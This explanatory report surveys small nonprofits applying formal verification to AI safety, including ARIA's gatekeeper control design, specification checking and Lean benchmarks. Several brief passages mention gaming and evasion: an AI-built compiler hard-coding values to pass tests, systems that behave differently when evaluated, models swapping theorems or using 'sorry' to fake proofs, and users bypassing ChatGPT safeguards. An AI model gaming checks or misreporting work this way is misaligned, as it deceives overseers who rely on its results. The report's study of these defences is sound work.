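# Small nonprofits that apply formal methods to AI safety, and who funds them

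## What are formal methods, and why apply them to AI safety?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does so. Engineers have used them for decades, mostly on systems whose failure could kill people or lose a great deal of money, such as flight software, chip designs and the core of an operating system. In the past few years, a handful of small nonprofits have tried to apply them to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. These groups, funded by grants, gifts and contracts, write precise requirements, build tools that translate English into such requirements, and verify software.

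### Testing and proof

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the one the programmer wanted. A proof covers every possible input, including the ones nobody thought of, because it works from the structure of the program and its data. For example, a proof can establish that a program handles every list correctly by showing that it handles the empty list, and that whenever it handles a list correctly, it also handles that list with one more item added.

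The difference between testing and proof matters most for faults that don't change the output. Suppose an AI rewrites a TLS library, the code that encrypts web traffic, and one branch in the new version depends on bits of the secret key. The output is correct and every test passes, but an attacker who measures the running time can learn the key. An attempt to prove that the timing never depends on the key fails at that branch. The example comes from de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). De Moura still regards testing as a useful complement to proof because it finds many bugs quickly and cheaply, but he worries that a program can overfit to any fixed set of tests. A C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents overfit in this way, with hard-coded values that satisfied its test suite.

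A proof needs something to prove, and that is the job of the formal specification, a requirement written in a logical language precise enough for a machine to check. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops the Lean programming language, recently set Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude to work on zlib, a compression library embedded in countless systems. Claude rewrote it in Lean, ran the new version against the library's existing tests, and then proved a theorem about it. In ordinary notation, for every piece of data *d* smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level *k*:

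decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*

The line means that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The size limit is there only because of how Claude built the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. The line doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it if the decompressor did the same. A proof establishes only what the specification states, so writing and testing specifications is a separate skill.

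Lean is also a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks proofs that people or AI systems write in it. The writer enters short commands, which Lean expands into a complete proof object with every step explicit. The kernel, a program of a few thousand lines, then checks that object. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the soundness of the result does not depend on the machinery outside the kernel. If a command is faulty or a language model hallucinates, the kernel rejects the resulting proof object. Anyone who distrusts the kernel can check the same object with a separate program, such as Nanoda, which is written in a different language. Kernels can still have bugs, and in July 2026 Lean fixed one that let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement accepted (Lean, 2026).

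Formal methods stayed at the margins of the software industry because they were expensive. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (not a proof-checking kernel). It had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than proofs would have. Language models change that trade-off, and proof is an unusually suitable task for them because the checker catches their mistakes. Morrison's experiment used no special tooling and little human guidance.

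A person still has to read the theorem's short statement and judge whether it is the right one, while a machine checks the long argument behind it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes this division of labour as a form of scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when an AI produces more than anyone can read. AI safety researchers were drawn to formal methods because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the argument.

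### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that people can demand a proof of safety even from an AI they have every reason to fear, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and proofs are easy to check whoever wrote them. They wanted to build this demand into machines through "proof-carrying code", which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and through hardware that runs only such code. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not operate without a proof that the job was safe. They expected that most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, whose insides they thought too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover the algorithms and then rewrite them as code that can be verified.

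A broader group, with Tegmark and Omohundro among them, gave the idea its general form and its name. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee resting on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
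- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

The world model is needed because the harm an output causes depends on its effects in the world. A rule about outputs alone could forbid a particular DNA sequence, but a rule against making pathogens needs a model that connects sequences with disease. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens each requested sequence against such a model and confirms that the risk stays below a set bound.

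The guarantee can be weaker than a complete proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof or sound bound concise enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing and automated attempts to break the system rank at the lower levels, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong. They place testing low because users found ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation by OpenAI, and because tests assume that the inputs in use will resemble the test inputs. That assumption fails if a system can recognise that it is being evaluated and behave accordingly.

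The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the world model, and the paper calculates how much. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system stays safe for *n* steps according to the model. The probability of safety in reality is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, the same proof guarantees a 99.9% probability of safety if the error is one in a million per step, but only about 37% if it is one in a thousand.

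Critics object that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, so they propose requiring safety across a range of possible human behaviour instead. This better reflects the limits of what the modeller knows, but it makes the proof harder to find. Other objections concern the gaps between what people want, what the specification states, what the program does and what happens in reality. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* treats these gaps as a substantial difficulty for formal methods of every kind.

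The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) turned the proposal into a research programme, which it funds with £59m. The first programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI system meant to work out the real-world consequences of an autonomous AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. Building one takes three kinds of work. First, AI models help human experts write the world model and the specifications, which people then audit. Second, another model searches for a proof that the agent's behaviour keeps the probability of harm below a stated bound, and a simple, formally verified checker confirms the proof. Third, further training turns a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. If the safety check fails in operation, control passes to a backup policy that performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

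Dalrymple aimed for one convincing demonstration in a narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA has since changed the plan and cancelled the machine-learning part.

### Proving things about AI, and proving software correct

The phrase "formal methods for AI safety" covers two different aims. One is to prove something about an AI system's behaviour, for example that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable, or that an agent's actions will not injure anyone. The other is to prove that software is correct when an AI wrote it or may one day attack it.

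Software correctness is a much easier target. The world model only has to list the possible inputs and what an attacker can do, and the specification concerns code, which already has an exact meaning. The AI's character doesn't matter. If a malicious model writes a compression library and supplies a valid proof of the theorem above, the library still returns the original data. In the procedure that the talk *Provably Safe AI* calls "vericoding", a person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and a small checker decides whether the proof is valid.

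Such proofs bear on AI safety only indirectly. AI now produces code faster than people can review it, and it also helps attackers find the flaws. Secure software in power grids, hospitals and data centres would limit the harm that a criminal using an AI model, or a misbehaving AI acting by itself, could do. Some evidence that verification offers this protection comes from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It put seL4 and other verified components into working vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attack by hired experts. But a proof about software assumes that the hardware works as specified, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through the hardware, so verified software can be only one of several layers of defence.

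Both aims were present from the start. The 2024 paper lists the verified rewriting of old, buggy software among its examples, and Tegmark and Omohundro put "provable cybersecurity" among the problems to solve before anyone tries to formalise the survival of humanity. Much of the recent work pursues software correctness. The field's newsletter changed its title from *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), and its issue for January to March 2026 reported a surge of writing on secure program synthesis, the automatic production of programs with security guarantees. The new title is slight evidence, but ARIA's decisions are better evidence because they came with funding. In the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann made cybersecurity the first field of application and the checking of AI-written work the centre of the programme.

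### Why nonprofits, and how money reaches them

Specifications and open tools are public goods. Once someone has published a sound specification of an encryption protocol, everyone can use it without leaving less for others, and the author can't easily charge for it. De Moura makes the same point about verified software components. Kleppmann adds that bugs harm users more than developers, so developers have reason to verify less than users would want.

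Amazon's cloud division has verified its Cedar authorisation engine in Lean, and Microsoft is doing the same for its cryptographic library. But companies verify what matters to their own products, and they may keep the tools they build to themselves. Investors have lately put a lot of money into start-ups that apply AI to mathematical proof, but *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) warned that this work does not improve the security of AI by default; somebody has to apply the tools to security problems. De Moura also sees a conflict of interest when one vendor supplies both the AI that writes the code and the system that verifies it.

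These arguments don't strictly require a nonprofit, since a university could also publish open tools. But academics are rewarded for papers, and the years of maintenance, documentation and user support that make a tool dependable produce few of them. Lean, for example, took more than twelve years of continuous development and has a team of 20. Atlas Computing, a US nonprofit that started in October 2023, offered an alternative in *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, where it promised to publish its product research and work with anyone building software from specifications. The case for a nonprofit is not a case for a very small one, however. Atlas later told supporters that its formal verification work made more sense at the scale of a focused research organisation, a larger nonprofit team with a single technical goal.

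Such groups have little to sell, so they depend on outside funding, and the form of that funding affects what they can do with it and what outsiders can learn. A grant supports a purpose and often leaves the recipient free to decide how to pursue it. Atlas Computing began with nearly $1 million, mainly from the software company Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for a few wealthy donors. Grants can also be narrow. The foundation Schmidt Sciences funded Atlas to build one tool, for generating, reviewing and validating specifications of computer code. A contract ties payment to agreed work. Governments buy research through contracts, and nonprofits also contract with each other. In 2024, Atlas made a contract with the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, to build prototypes.

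Many individual donors give through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account at a host institution. The donor pays money in, takes any tax deduction immediately, and later advises the host where to send it. The host makes the payment, so the recipient's records may show only the name of a financial institution, not the donor's.

A new group may also lack charitable status or its own accounts. An established organisation, called a fiscal host, then receives and spends the money on its behalf, usually keeping a percentage as a fee. This lets work begin within weeks, but the group's income and spending are recorded in the host's accounts, where outsiders can seldom identify them.

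## How is a requirement in English turned into a specification a machine can check?

Much of what these groups do with their money belongs to a single process, which starts with a sentence in English and ends with a proof that a machine has checked. It has six steps:

1. Someone states the requirement in English.
2. A person or an AI writes a candidate formal statement of it. When an AI does this, the step is called autoformalization.
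3. People and tests validate the candidate, which means checking that it expresses what the author of the requirement meant.
4. A programmer or an AI writes the code.
5. A person or an AI writes a proof that the code meets the specification.
6. A proof assistant checks the proof.

Engineers often have to return to earlier steps, because a failed proof can reveal a mistake in the specification as well as in the code. Some companies already work this way. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Varun Pant, who leads formal-verification teams at Amazon's cloud division, described a workflow in which a person writes the specification in Lean, or writes it in English for an AI to formalise. Someone then reviews the result or tries it on concrete cases. For short programs, AI can now do steps 4 and 5 with almost no help. Step 3 still needs people, because the specification has to match what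 someone intends, and often nobody has written that down in full.

### A worked example: sorting a list

Suppose the requirement is "sort this list of numbers from smallest to largest". An obvious first attempt at a formal statement is that the output is in order. In Lean it looks roughly like this:

`∀ xs, IsSorted (sort xs)`

Suppose the specification requires that, for every list *xs*, the output of the sorting function is in order, meaning that no item is larger than a later one. A reviewer in a hurry might well approve it. But a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items that could be in the wrong order. The proof is trivial, and Lean's kernel accepts it. The mistake in the specification was made at step 2, and nothing after step 3 could have caught it.

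A single example would have been enough. Given [3, 1, 2], the program returns [], which is plainly not what anyone wanted. The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input:

`∀ xs, IsSorted (sort xs) ∧ List.Perm (sort xs) xs`

The symbol ∧ means "and", and `List.Perm` means that every value occurs equally often in both lists. If `List.Perm` were replaced by the weaker condition that the same values appear in both lists, a program could drop duplicates and turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2].

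*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "unsound" and "incomplete" for the two ways a specification can go wrong. A specification is sound if every program that does what the person wanted satisfies it, and complete if every program that satisfies it does what the person wanted. The first sorting statement is sound but incomplete, because the program that returns nothing also satisfies it. Requiring each item to be strictly larger than the one before it would be unsound, because no correct program could meet that requirement on the list [2, 2]. The repaired statement is both sound and complete for numbers, because a list of numbers has only one sorted rearrangement.

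An English requirement to sort a list may not determine a single correct output when the items are more complicated than numbers. If the task is to sort invoices by date, two invoices from the same day could come out in either order. The English leaves open whether they should keep their original order, so somebody has to decide.

Once the statement is settled, the code and the proof can follow. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-part statement for merge sort, an algorithm that splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. The natural proof is by induction on the length of the list. A list with fewer than two items is already in order, and the algorithm returns it unchanged. Each half of a longer list is shorter than the whole, so the proof may assume that the algorithm sorts it correctly. The last step is to show that merging two sorted lists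 gives a sorted list with exactly the items of both. The merged list is sorted because the merge always takes the smaller of the two front items, so no later item can be smaller.

Barrett and colleagues state a second theorem, that merge sort needs at most *n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ comparisons for *n* items, or at most 10,000 for a list of 1,000. The first theorem doesn't imply this bound, so anyone who cares about speed has to put the bound in the specification.

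An AI that has to produce a Lean file that compiles could change the theorem into an easier one, or use `sorry`, a command that stands in for a missing proof and lets unfinished work compile. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore accepted a proof only if the theorem was byte-for-byte identical to the original and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, which rules out `sorry`. They then rechecked each accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

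### Checking a specification against what people meant

People can look for evidence that *S* differs from *C*, but nobody can prove that the two are equal when *C* exists only as an intention. The easiest way to start is with examples. A tester checks the specification against pairs of inputs and outputs, some right and some wrong. The specification is unsound if it rejects a right output and incomplete if it accepts a wrong one.

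Property-based testing generates many such cases automatically. Feng and Sergey used it in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) to find missing conditions in 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks. Kim (2026) recommends testing alongside proof, because a property that passes the tests is worth trying to prove.

Useful wrong outputs are harder to come by than right ones, because they have to be plausible. Testers can produce them by mutation, which means introducing small faults into a correct program, running it and keeping the outputs that change. Xie and colleagues did this for VeriContest, their benchmark of 1,006 programming-competition problems in the language Rust. An AI wrote five plausible but flawed versions of each program, and other tools made further changes to the code or directly to its outputs. The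 team aimed for ten wrong outputs for every right one.

One of the problems asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, with −1 for both if the number is absent. Its specification accepted the answer [−9, −8] because it did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative. Mutation exposed 60 incomplete specifications in a collection that experts had already reviewed, which is a reason not to rely on expert review alone. However, Xie and colleagues could turn only 85% of the specifications into programs that run on test cases. People had to review the rest by hand, including those that make claims about infinitely many values.

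Back-translation helps people who can't read Lean check a formal statement. A second AI model, which sees only the formal statement, translates it into English, and the author compares the result with the original requirement. This should catch plainly wrong conditions. It is less likely to catch missing ones. For example, the first sorting statement would be translated as "the output is in order", which sounds like a fair description of sorting. A model may also recognise a function's name and describe what such functions usually do, so it helps to remove the names first.

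Another check is to have two people or models formalise the same requirement separately and then try to prove the results equivalent. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this idea. For each of its 161 problems, an AI writes a specification in Lean and has to prove it equivalent to a hidden reference that a person wrote. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the benchmark with three AI agents and found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. Thakur, Lee and colleagues reviewed every finding and accepted them all.

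Most of these errors were slips in writing Lean. In the most common one, a person wrote "P and Q" but meant "if P, then Q". In a sorting specification, for example, "if the list is not empty, its first item is the smallest" would become "the list is not empty and its first item is the smallest", which no correct program can satisfy when the input is empty. The agents' specifications had few such slips, and their errors were mostly missing conditions.

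In 13 other cases the reference was sound, but the AI's specification reflected a different, also defensible, reading of the English. The differences mostly concerned inputs at the edge of the permitted range. Sosso and colleagues tried to address this by prompting Claude for every admissible reading of a problem. Among the 80 problems with sound references, the number of matches rose only from 61 to 65. Generating more readings doesn't help much when the requirement is vague, and it is quicker to ask the person who wrote it.

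An equivalence check can also miss errors, because two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Two of Claude's matches were of this kind. Proving the code correct does not replace these checks either. In 34 cases, Claude wrote a program and proved it correct against a reference specification that was itself flawed.

All of these methods still need a human reader, but some reduce how much that person has to read. Yanahama and Sannai (2026) built a tool that traces which definitions can affect the meaning of a final theorem. The reviewer reads only those definitions, and the kernel checks the rest. In three projects that consist mostly of proofs, the tool cut the material to review by 94–99%. It cut only 27% in a project on XMSS, a digital signature scheme, because that project consists largely of definitions. One project is weak evidence, but it suggests that work in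 cryptography, a field in which several of the nonprofits work, may remain laborious to review.

### How well AI does each step

The VeriContest benchmark tests writing specifications, code and proofs, both separately and together. In May 2026 Xie and colleagues reported results for ten models, of which GPT-5.5 did best. It wrote correct code from the English description for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. Given the specification and the code, it found a proof for only 13.8%. It produced the specification, code and proof from the description alone for 6.8%.

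Five months later, proof was no longer the obstacle. Serbanuta and colleagues at the verification company Asymptotic translated the benchmark's programs and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems, covering every problem, in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. When they ran the benchmark again with a cheaper model trying each theorem first, the recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643.

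The two sets of results are not directly comparable. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each problem in Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs, while Opus 5.5 worked as an agent in a different tool, with up to three hours and 40 official checks per theorem. Opus 5.5 seldom needed the extra checks, since 71% of its proofs passed the first one. The change of tool doesn't explain the gap either. When Serbanuta and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's own Verus protocol, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on only one.

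That experiment did not measure autoformalization, because its specifications came with the benchmark. GPT-5.5's 57.2% does measure it, but that result dates from May, and current models would probably score higher. *Verus-SpecGym*, a benchmark of 581 tasks that test only the translation from English, reports that agents are highly accurate overall but still miss some intended conditions and edge cases.

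Scores on CLEVER depend heavily on who decides whether a specification is right. In 2025 the best systems completed one of the 161 problems from English to proof. In 2026 Sosso and colleagues' best agent completed 59 by the same criterion, with newer models, better tools and more time than the original ten-minute limit. They then let each agent prove its programs against its own specifications, and counted a success only if the specification was a valid reading of the English. Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 problems that could be solved. Most of the gap between 59 and 151 comes from flawed reference specifications and from English that can be read in more than one way. The higher figure is probably closer to Claude's real ability, but it relies on the agents' own judgments of which specifications were valid. The researchers inspected those judgments, but no proof-checking kernel can certify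 them.

Scores on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean problems, have also risen fast. In a 2025 evaluation that supplied the specifications, nine models together solved 25.4% of the problems, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). By March 2026, *WybeCoder* had reported 64.6% for GPT-5, with sixteen agents working on each problem. Writing the specification is a task that is harder to judge, and *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* reports 86.6% on it with Claude Opus 4.5. Its method splits the English into single requirements and writes tests for each one. When a test fails, the system repairs only the part of the specification that covers that test's requirement.

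All these benchmarks use small, self-contained problems, and most of the descriptions were written to be clear to strangers. A hospital's requirements for its patient records are longer, and people in the hospital may disagree about them. High scores on competition problems are good evidence of the ability to write proofs, since a longer program mostly requires more of the same work. They are weaker evidence of the ability to write specifications, because the hard part is often finding out what people want.

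### Atlas Computing's specification tool

Cryptography is a sensible place to start with autoformalization because its requirements are public standards that many programs implement and that were written with precision in mind. Experts can still miss a mistake in a specification. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library, had a wrong rounding constant in its formal specification of ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers. A proof against that specification would certify the wrong function. Symbolic Software was in an open dispute with the library's maintainers at the time, but anyone can check this claim against the published standard.

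Atlas Computing's early plan described tools to generate specifications from English, tools to help people compare them and find edge cases, and tools to write the programs and prove them correct. Atlas went on to develop the Specification IDE, which concentrates on the specification. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a program in which engineers write and inspect code. Evan Miyazono, who leads Atlas, told supporters in March 2025 that the prototype would formalise English descriptions of cryptography, and that he hoped to try the same framework on other kinds of policy. Atlas agreed with the Beneficial AI Foundation, another nonprofit, that Atlas would generate and validate specifications and the foundation would verify that code met them. Schmidt Sciences, which paid for the tool, expected it to help test the accuracy of AI systems that write code.

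The design gave validation and generation equal weight, and later evidence supports that choice. It is much less clear whether the tool worked. Atlas promised demonstrations on its blog and in its code repository, but Miyazono mentioned neither the tool nor any result from it in his November 2025 update to supporters or his February 2026 update. Without a published test, outsiders cannot compare it with the systems above.

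Duclos (2026), in *From natural language to cryptographic protocol specifications*, measured how well language models write input for CPSA, a program that analyses cryptographic protocols. Frontier models produced syntactically valid specifications 97% of the time, and a small model that runs on modest hardware did so 71% of the time. Adding reference examples to the prompt improved the output, but adding instructions made it worse. CPSA can read a syntactically valid specification, but that specification may still describe the wrong protocol.

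Microsoft has gone further with its own library, SymCrypt. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, published by Microsoft in July 2026, describes how its engineers write published standards in Lean, translate the Rust code into Lean with a tool called Aeneas, and prove that the code matches the standards. According to Microsoft Research, AI agents write many of the proofs, while people review the formal standards and the main properties. The first release includes the code, specifications and proofs for ML-KEM and SHA-3, a standard for computing digital fingerprints of data. This is close to what Atlas wanted to make possible for cryptography, but Atlas was aiming at a tool for other people's code, while Microsoft built its work around one library.

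### CSLib and the bignum project

The sorting specification was short because somebody had already defined "sorted" and "rearrangement" in Lean. Without shared definitions, each project has to write its own and may get them wrong. Mathematicians who use Lean have a large common library, Mathlib, and CSLib is an attempt to build the equivalent for computer science. CSLib's steering committee, whose members come from universities, Amazon, Google DeepMind and the organisation behind Lean, announced the project in *CSLib launch* on 20 February 2026. Alexandre Rademaker of Atlas is one of the project's two technical leads.

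One of the project's two parts is a collection of definitions, algorithms and proofs. When Barrett and colleagues wrote their paper, the collection held several models of computation and a few elementary sorting and searching algorithms. They expected it to cover many of the algorithms in a typical undergraduate course by the end of 2026.

The other part concerns everyday code, which changes stored values step by step and is awkward to reason about in Lean directly. CSLib's answer is Boole, an intermediate language that looks like simple pseudocode. One of Barrett and colleagues' examples is a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to *n* − 1. The programmer supplies an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every round of the loop. Here it is that when the counter is at *i*, the running total equals *i*(*i* − 1)/2. Software then generates the facts that need proof:

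- The invariant holds at the start, when *i* and the total are both 0.
- Each round preserves it, because *i*(*i* − 1)/2 + *i* = (*i* + 1)*i*/2.
- When the loop ends, *i* equals *n*, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

An automatic solver can prove all of them. The long-term plan is to translate languages such as Rust and C++ into Boole, so that a question about ordinary software becomes a set of Lean theorems. Barrett and colleagues hope to help verify at least one sizeable real system by the end of 2027, although they call the roadmap tentative.

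CSLib needs validation as much as any other specification. Its method for measuring running time counts only the operations that a programmer has marked by hand, so a forgotten mark would produce a true theorem about the wrong quantity. Barrett and colleagues also worry about buggy AI-generated definitions, and they require people to review everything that enters the library. This protects the definitions that others will depend on, but it limits the library's growth to the speed of human review.

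Rademaker has also started a project to bring Amazon's s2n-bignum library into Lean. The library does arithmetic on the very large whole numbers that cryptography uses. Its programmers wrote the code by hand in assembly language, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions. Harrison (2024) explains in *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* that Amazon has verified every function and wrote the code so that its timing does not reveal secrets. The existing proofs are in HOL Light, an older proof assistant. Moving them to Lean would let people who work in Lean build on the results, though it doesn't make Amazon's code any more correct. The port already depends on CSLib.

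Reservoir's *Bignum-Lean* sets out the three parts of a specification at this level. The precondition describes the state of the processor before the code runs, and the postcondition describes the state afterwards. The frame lists the registers and areas of memory that the code may change. Without the frame, a multiplication routine could put the right product in the right place, overwrite a secret key elsewhere, and still meet its specification. The port also includes a decoder that reads the bytes of a compiled program, so that the theorems concern the instructions the processor executes.

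By May 2026 the first two of the port's twelve phases were complete. It could verify a two-instruction program, and it could verify longer programs without branches by dividing them into chunks. Support for branches, memory access, loops and arithmetic on large numbers was still to come, followed by a second version for Intel-type processors. The port was therefore still far from able to verify Amazon's actual cryptographic routines.

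## Which nonprofits do this work, and what does each produce?

How many nonprofits apply formal methods to AI safety depends on what counts as one. A workable test has four conditions:

- the group is not for profit;
- it is small, with a few dozen staff at most;
- formal specification or verification is one of its main activities;
- it gives AI safety as a reason for the work.

Atlas Computing meets all the criteria. The Beneficial AI Foundation, the research group CORAL, and the Topos Institute and its UK arm also meet them, with some reservations. GLAIVE and Coherence Research, two linked groups of mathematicians, apply formal methods to AI safety, but it is unclear whether either is a nonprofit.

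This report covers only small nonprofits, so it excludes universities, which do much of the related research. Universities lead 16 of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists. Independent researchers lead two, a limited company leads one, and Topos Research UK, GLAIVE and the Israeli charity ALTER lead the other three.

The Lean FRO, the focused research organisation that develops Lean, is a borderline case. It is a small nonprofit, and verification is central to its work, but it builds Lean for everyone who wants machine-checked proofs, including mathematicians and AI start-ups. In *Signal Shot Pre-Launch* (2026), de Moura bases the case for Lean on its openness, its independence from any single company and its wide use, with more than 200,000 installations in code editors. AI safety is one use among many, so the Lean FRO is better seen as a supplier to these groups than as one of them. The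 groups gain a lot from its work. In one project that Lean FRO (2026) presented, people working with AI took 27 working days to verify the borrow checker of the programming language Move, which stops programs from misusing shared data. The estimate without AI was five to six months.

A newer nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), may qualify later. Its founders come from cryptography and other fields, and they want to define AI safety as precisely as cryptographers define secure encryption. By one standard definition, a cipher is secure if an attacker who picks two messages and sees one of them encrypted can't do noticeably better than guessing which one it was. With a definition like this, designers can try to prove that a system is secure, and can sometimes prove that a goal is impossible. RESI also plans to study whether a guarantee still holds when people combine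 a safe component with other models, tools and institutions. It still describes its mechanisms as future work, so there is little to compare yet.

### Topos Institute and Topos Research UK

The Topos Institute is a US nonprofit that builds software and does mathematical research, mostly in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things relate and combine. Its chief executive, Brendan Fong, said in FreakTakes' *A Category Theory-Inspired BBN* that Topos is a nonprofit because academia doesn't reward maintaining software, university departments often prefer breadth to a team of specialists in one field, and start-ups have to serve their investors. Topos is funded by grants, contracts and gifts from sources including DARPA, ARIA, foundations, technology companies and wealthy individuals.

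Topos also works on climate models and the engineering of large aircraft, so AI safety is only one of its reasons for doing this research. It is the main reason for the ARIA-funded project at Topos Research UK. The British work therefore passes the test more easily than the institute as a whole.

Topos Institute's best-known tool is CatColab, which it describes as a structured model editor with "domain-specific logics". Each logic specifies what kinds of parts a model may contain and how they fit together. One logic is for causal loop diagrams, in which arrows between quantities carry a plus or minus sign. Suppose a higher electricity price lowers demand, and higher demand raises the price. The first arrow is negative and the second is positive, so their product is negative. This means the loop is balancing, and a rise in the price sets off changes that push it down again. If both arrows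 were negative, the product would be positive and the loop would amplify any change.

A drawing program stores such a diagram as lines and labels, but software with the rules for signs built in can search a model with hundreds of arrows for loops that amplify change. Doing this by hand is tedious and error-prone. Version 0.2, released in February 2025, added causal loop diagrams, user accounts, permissions and discrete exterior calculus, a way of writing the equations of physics on a grid.

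In the guaranteed safe AI proposal, CatColab helps build the world model on which a safety proof would depend, but it doesn't produce the proof. Fong's example is the British power grid. Engineers, economists and local planners each understand part of it, and they need to agree on one precise model before anyone can say what an AI managing the grid must never do. As a shared editor, CatColab helps them reach that agreement, but it can't verify that the model is true.

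Topos Research UK develops theory for the next difficulty, which is that a model of a whole grid is too large to analyse in one piece. David Jaz Myers leads the project, with Sophie Libkind, Owen Lynch and David Spivak of Topos and James Fairbanks of the University of Florida. ARIA describes the aim as an auditable model of the environment in which an AI system will operate, designed jointly by experts, the people affected and software. The framework, formerly called double categorical systems theory, is now called the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS. It is a general theory of how to build systems out of smaller parts.

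The word "double" refers to two kinds of relation between systems. One system can be connected to another, as a generator is to a power line. One model can also simplify another. The theory describes how the two relations interact.

Suppose two generators feed a line that can carry 100 megawatts. The detailed model of each generator has thousands of equations, so an engineer replaces it with a simple model that specifies only a maximum output of 50 megawatts. Together, the simple models imply that the line is never overloaded. This inference is sound if the connected simple models are a valid simplification of the connected detailed models. Here they obviously are, because the engineer only has to add two numbers. But if each generator adjusts its output in response to the other, each limit may hold only as long as the other does, and the argument can become circular. A good theory of composition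 sets out when the inference is valid, and covers many kinds of model at once.

ARIA has high hopes for this work. Ammann's version of *Safeguarded AI* compares the most ambitious outcome to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most of today's databases. The comparison fits in one respect, because Codd's theory also let people combine information without knowing how a machine stored it. But companies showed the relational model's value by building products on it, and DOTS has no comparable use yet.

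When ARIA narrowed the programme in 2025, it kept DOTS as one of the three main parts. The mathematician John Baez wrote in a blog post, Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), that Myers, Libkind and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole framework by September 2026. It is unclear whether they finished it. ARIA lists the Topos project as active. According to MATS's *Sophie Libkind*, Libkind and Myers jointly lead the programme's theory area.

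### ALTER and CORAL

David Manheim directs the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a charity in Israel. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and early board member, used a grant from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme to recruit a researcher for her agenda, as she wrote in *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*. The fund belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists $320,000 from the fund, most of which ALTER returned. It also lists $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for Kosoy's line of research and $423,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

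ALTER no longer passes the test, because its main work is AI policy. In its mid-2026 update, ALTER (2026) describes helping to draft international standards, including one on human oversight of AI systems. It calls Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), "substantively separate", although it still pays her salary and does some administration. CORAL is a project in Delaware with a fiscal host. The separation was gradual. By the end of 2023, most of ALTER's mathematical work ran through a US affiliate whose fiscal host was Ashgro.

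CORAL's place on the list is also debatable, because it proves theorems about idealised agents and does not write specifications for particular programs or check its proofs by machine. But Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the eventual aim is to prove that methods of aligning AI work under clearly defined assumptions. That is verification in a broad sense, and the stated reason for it is AI safety.

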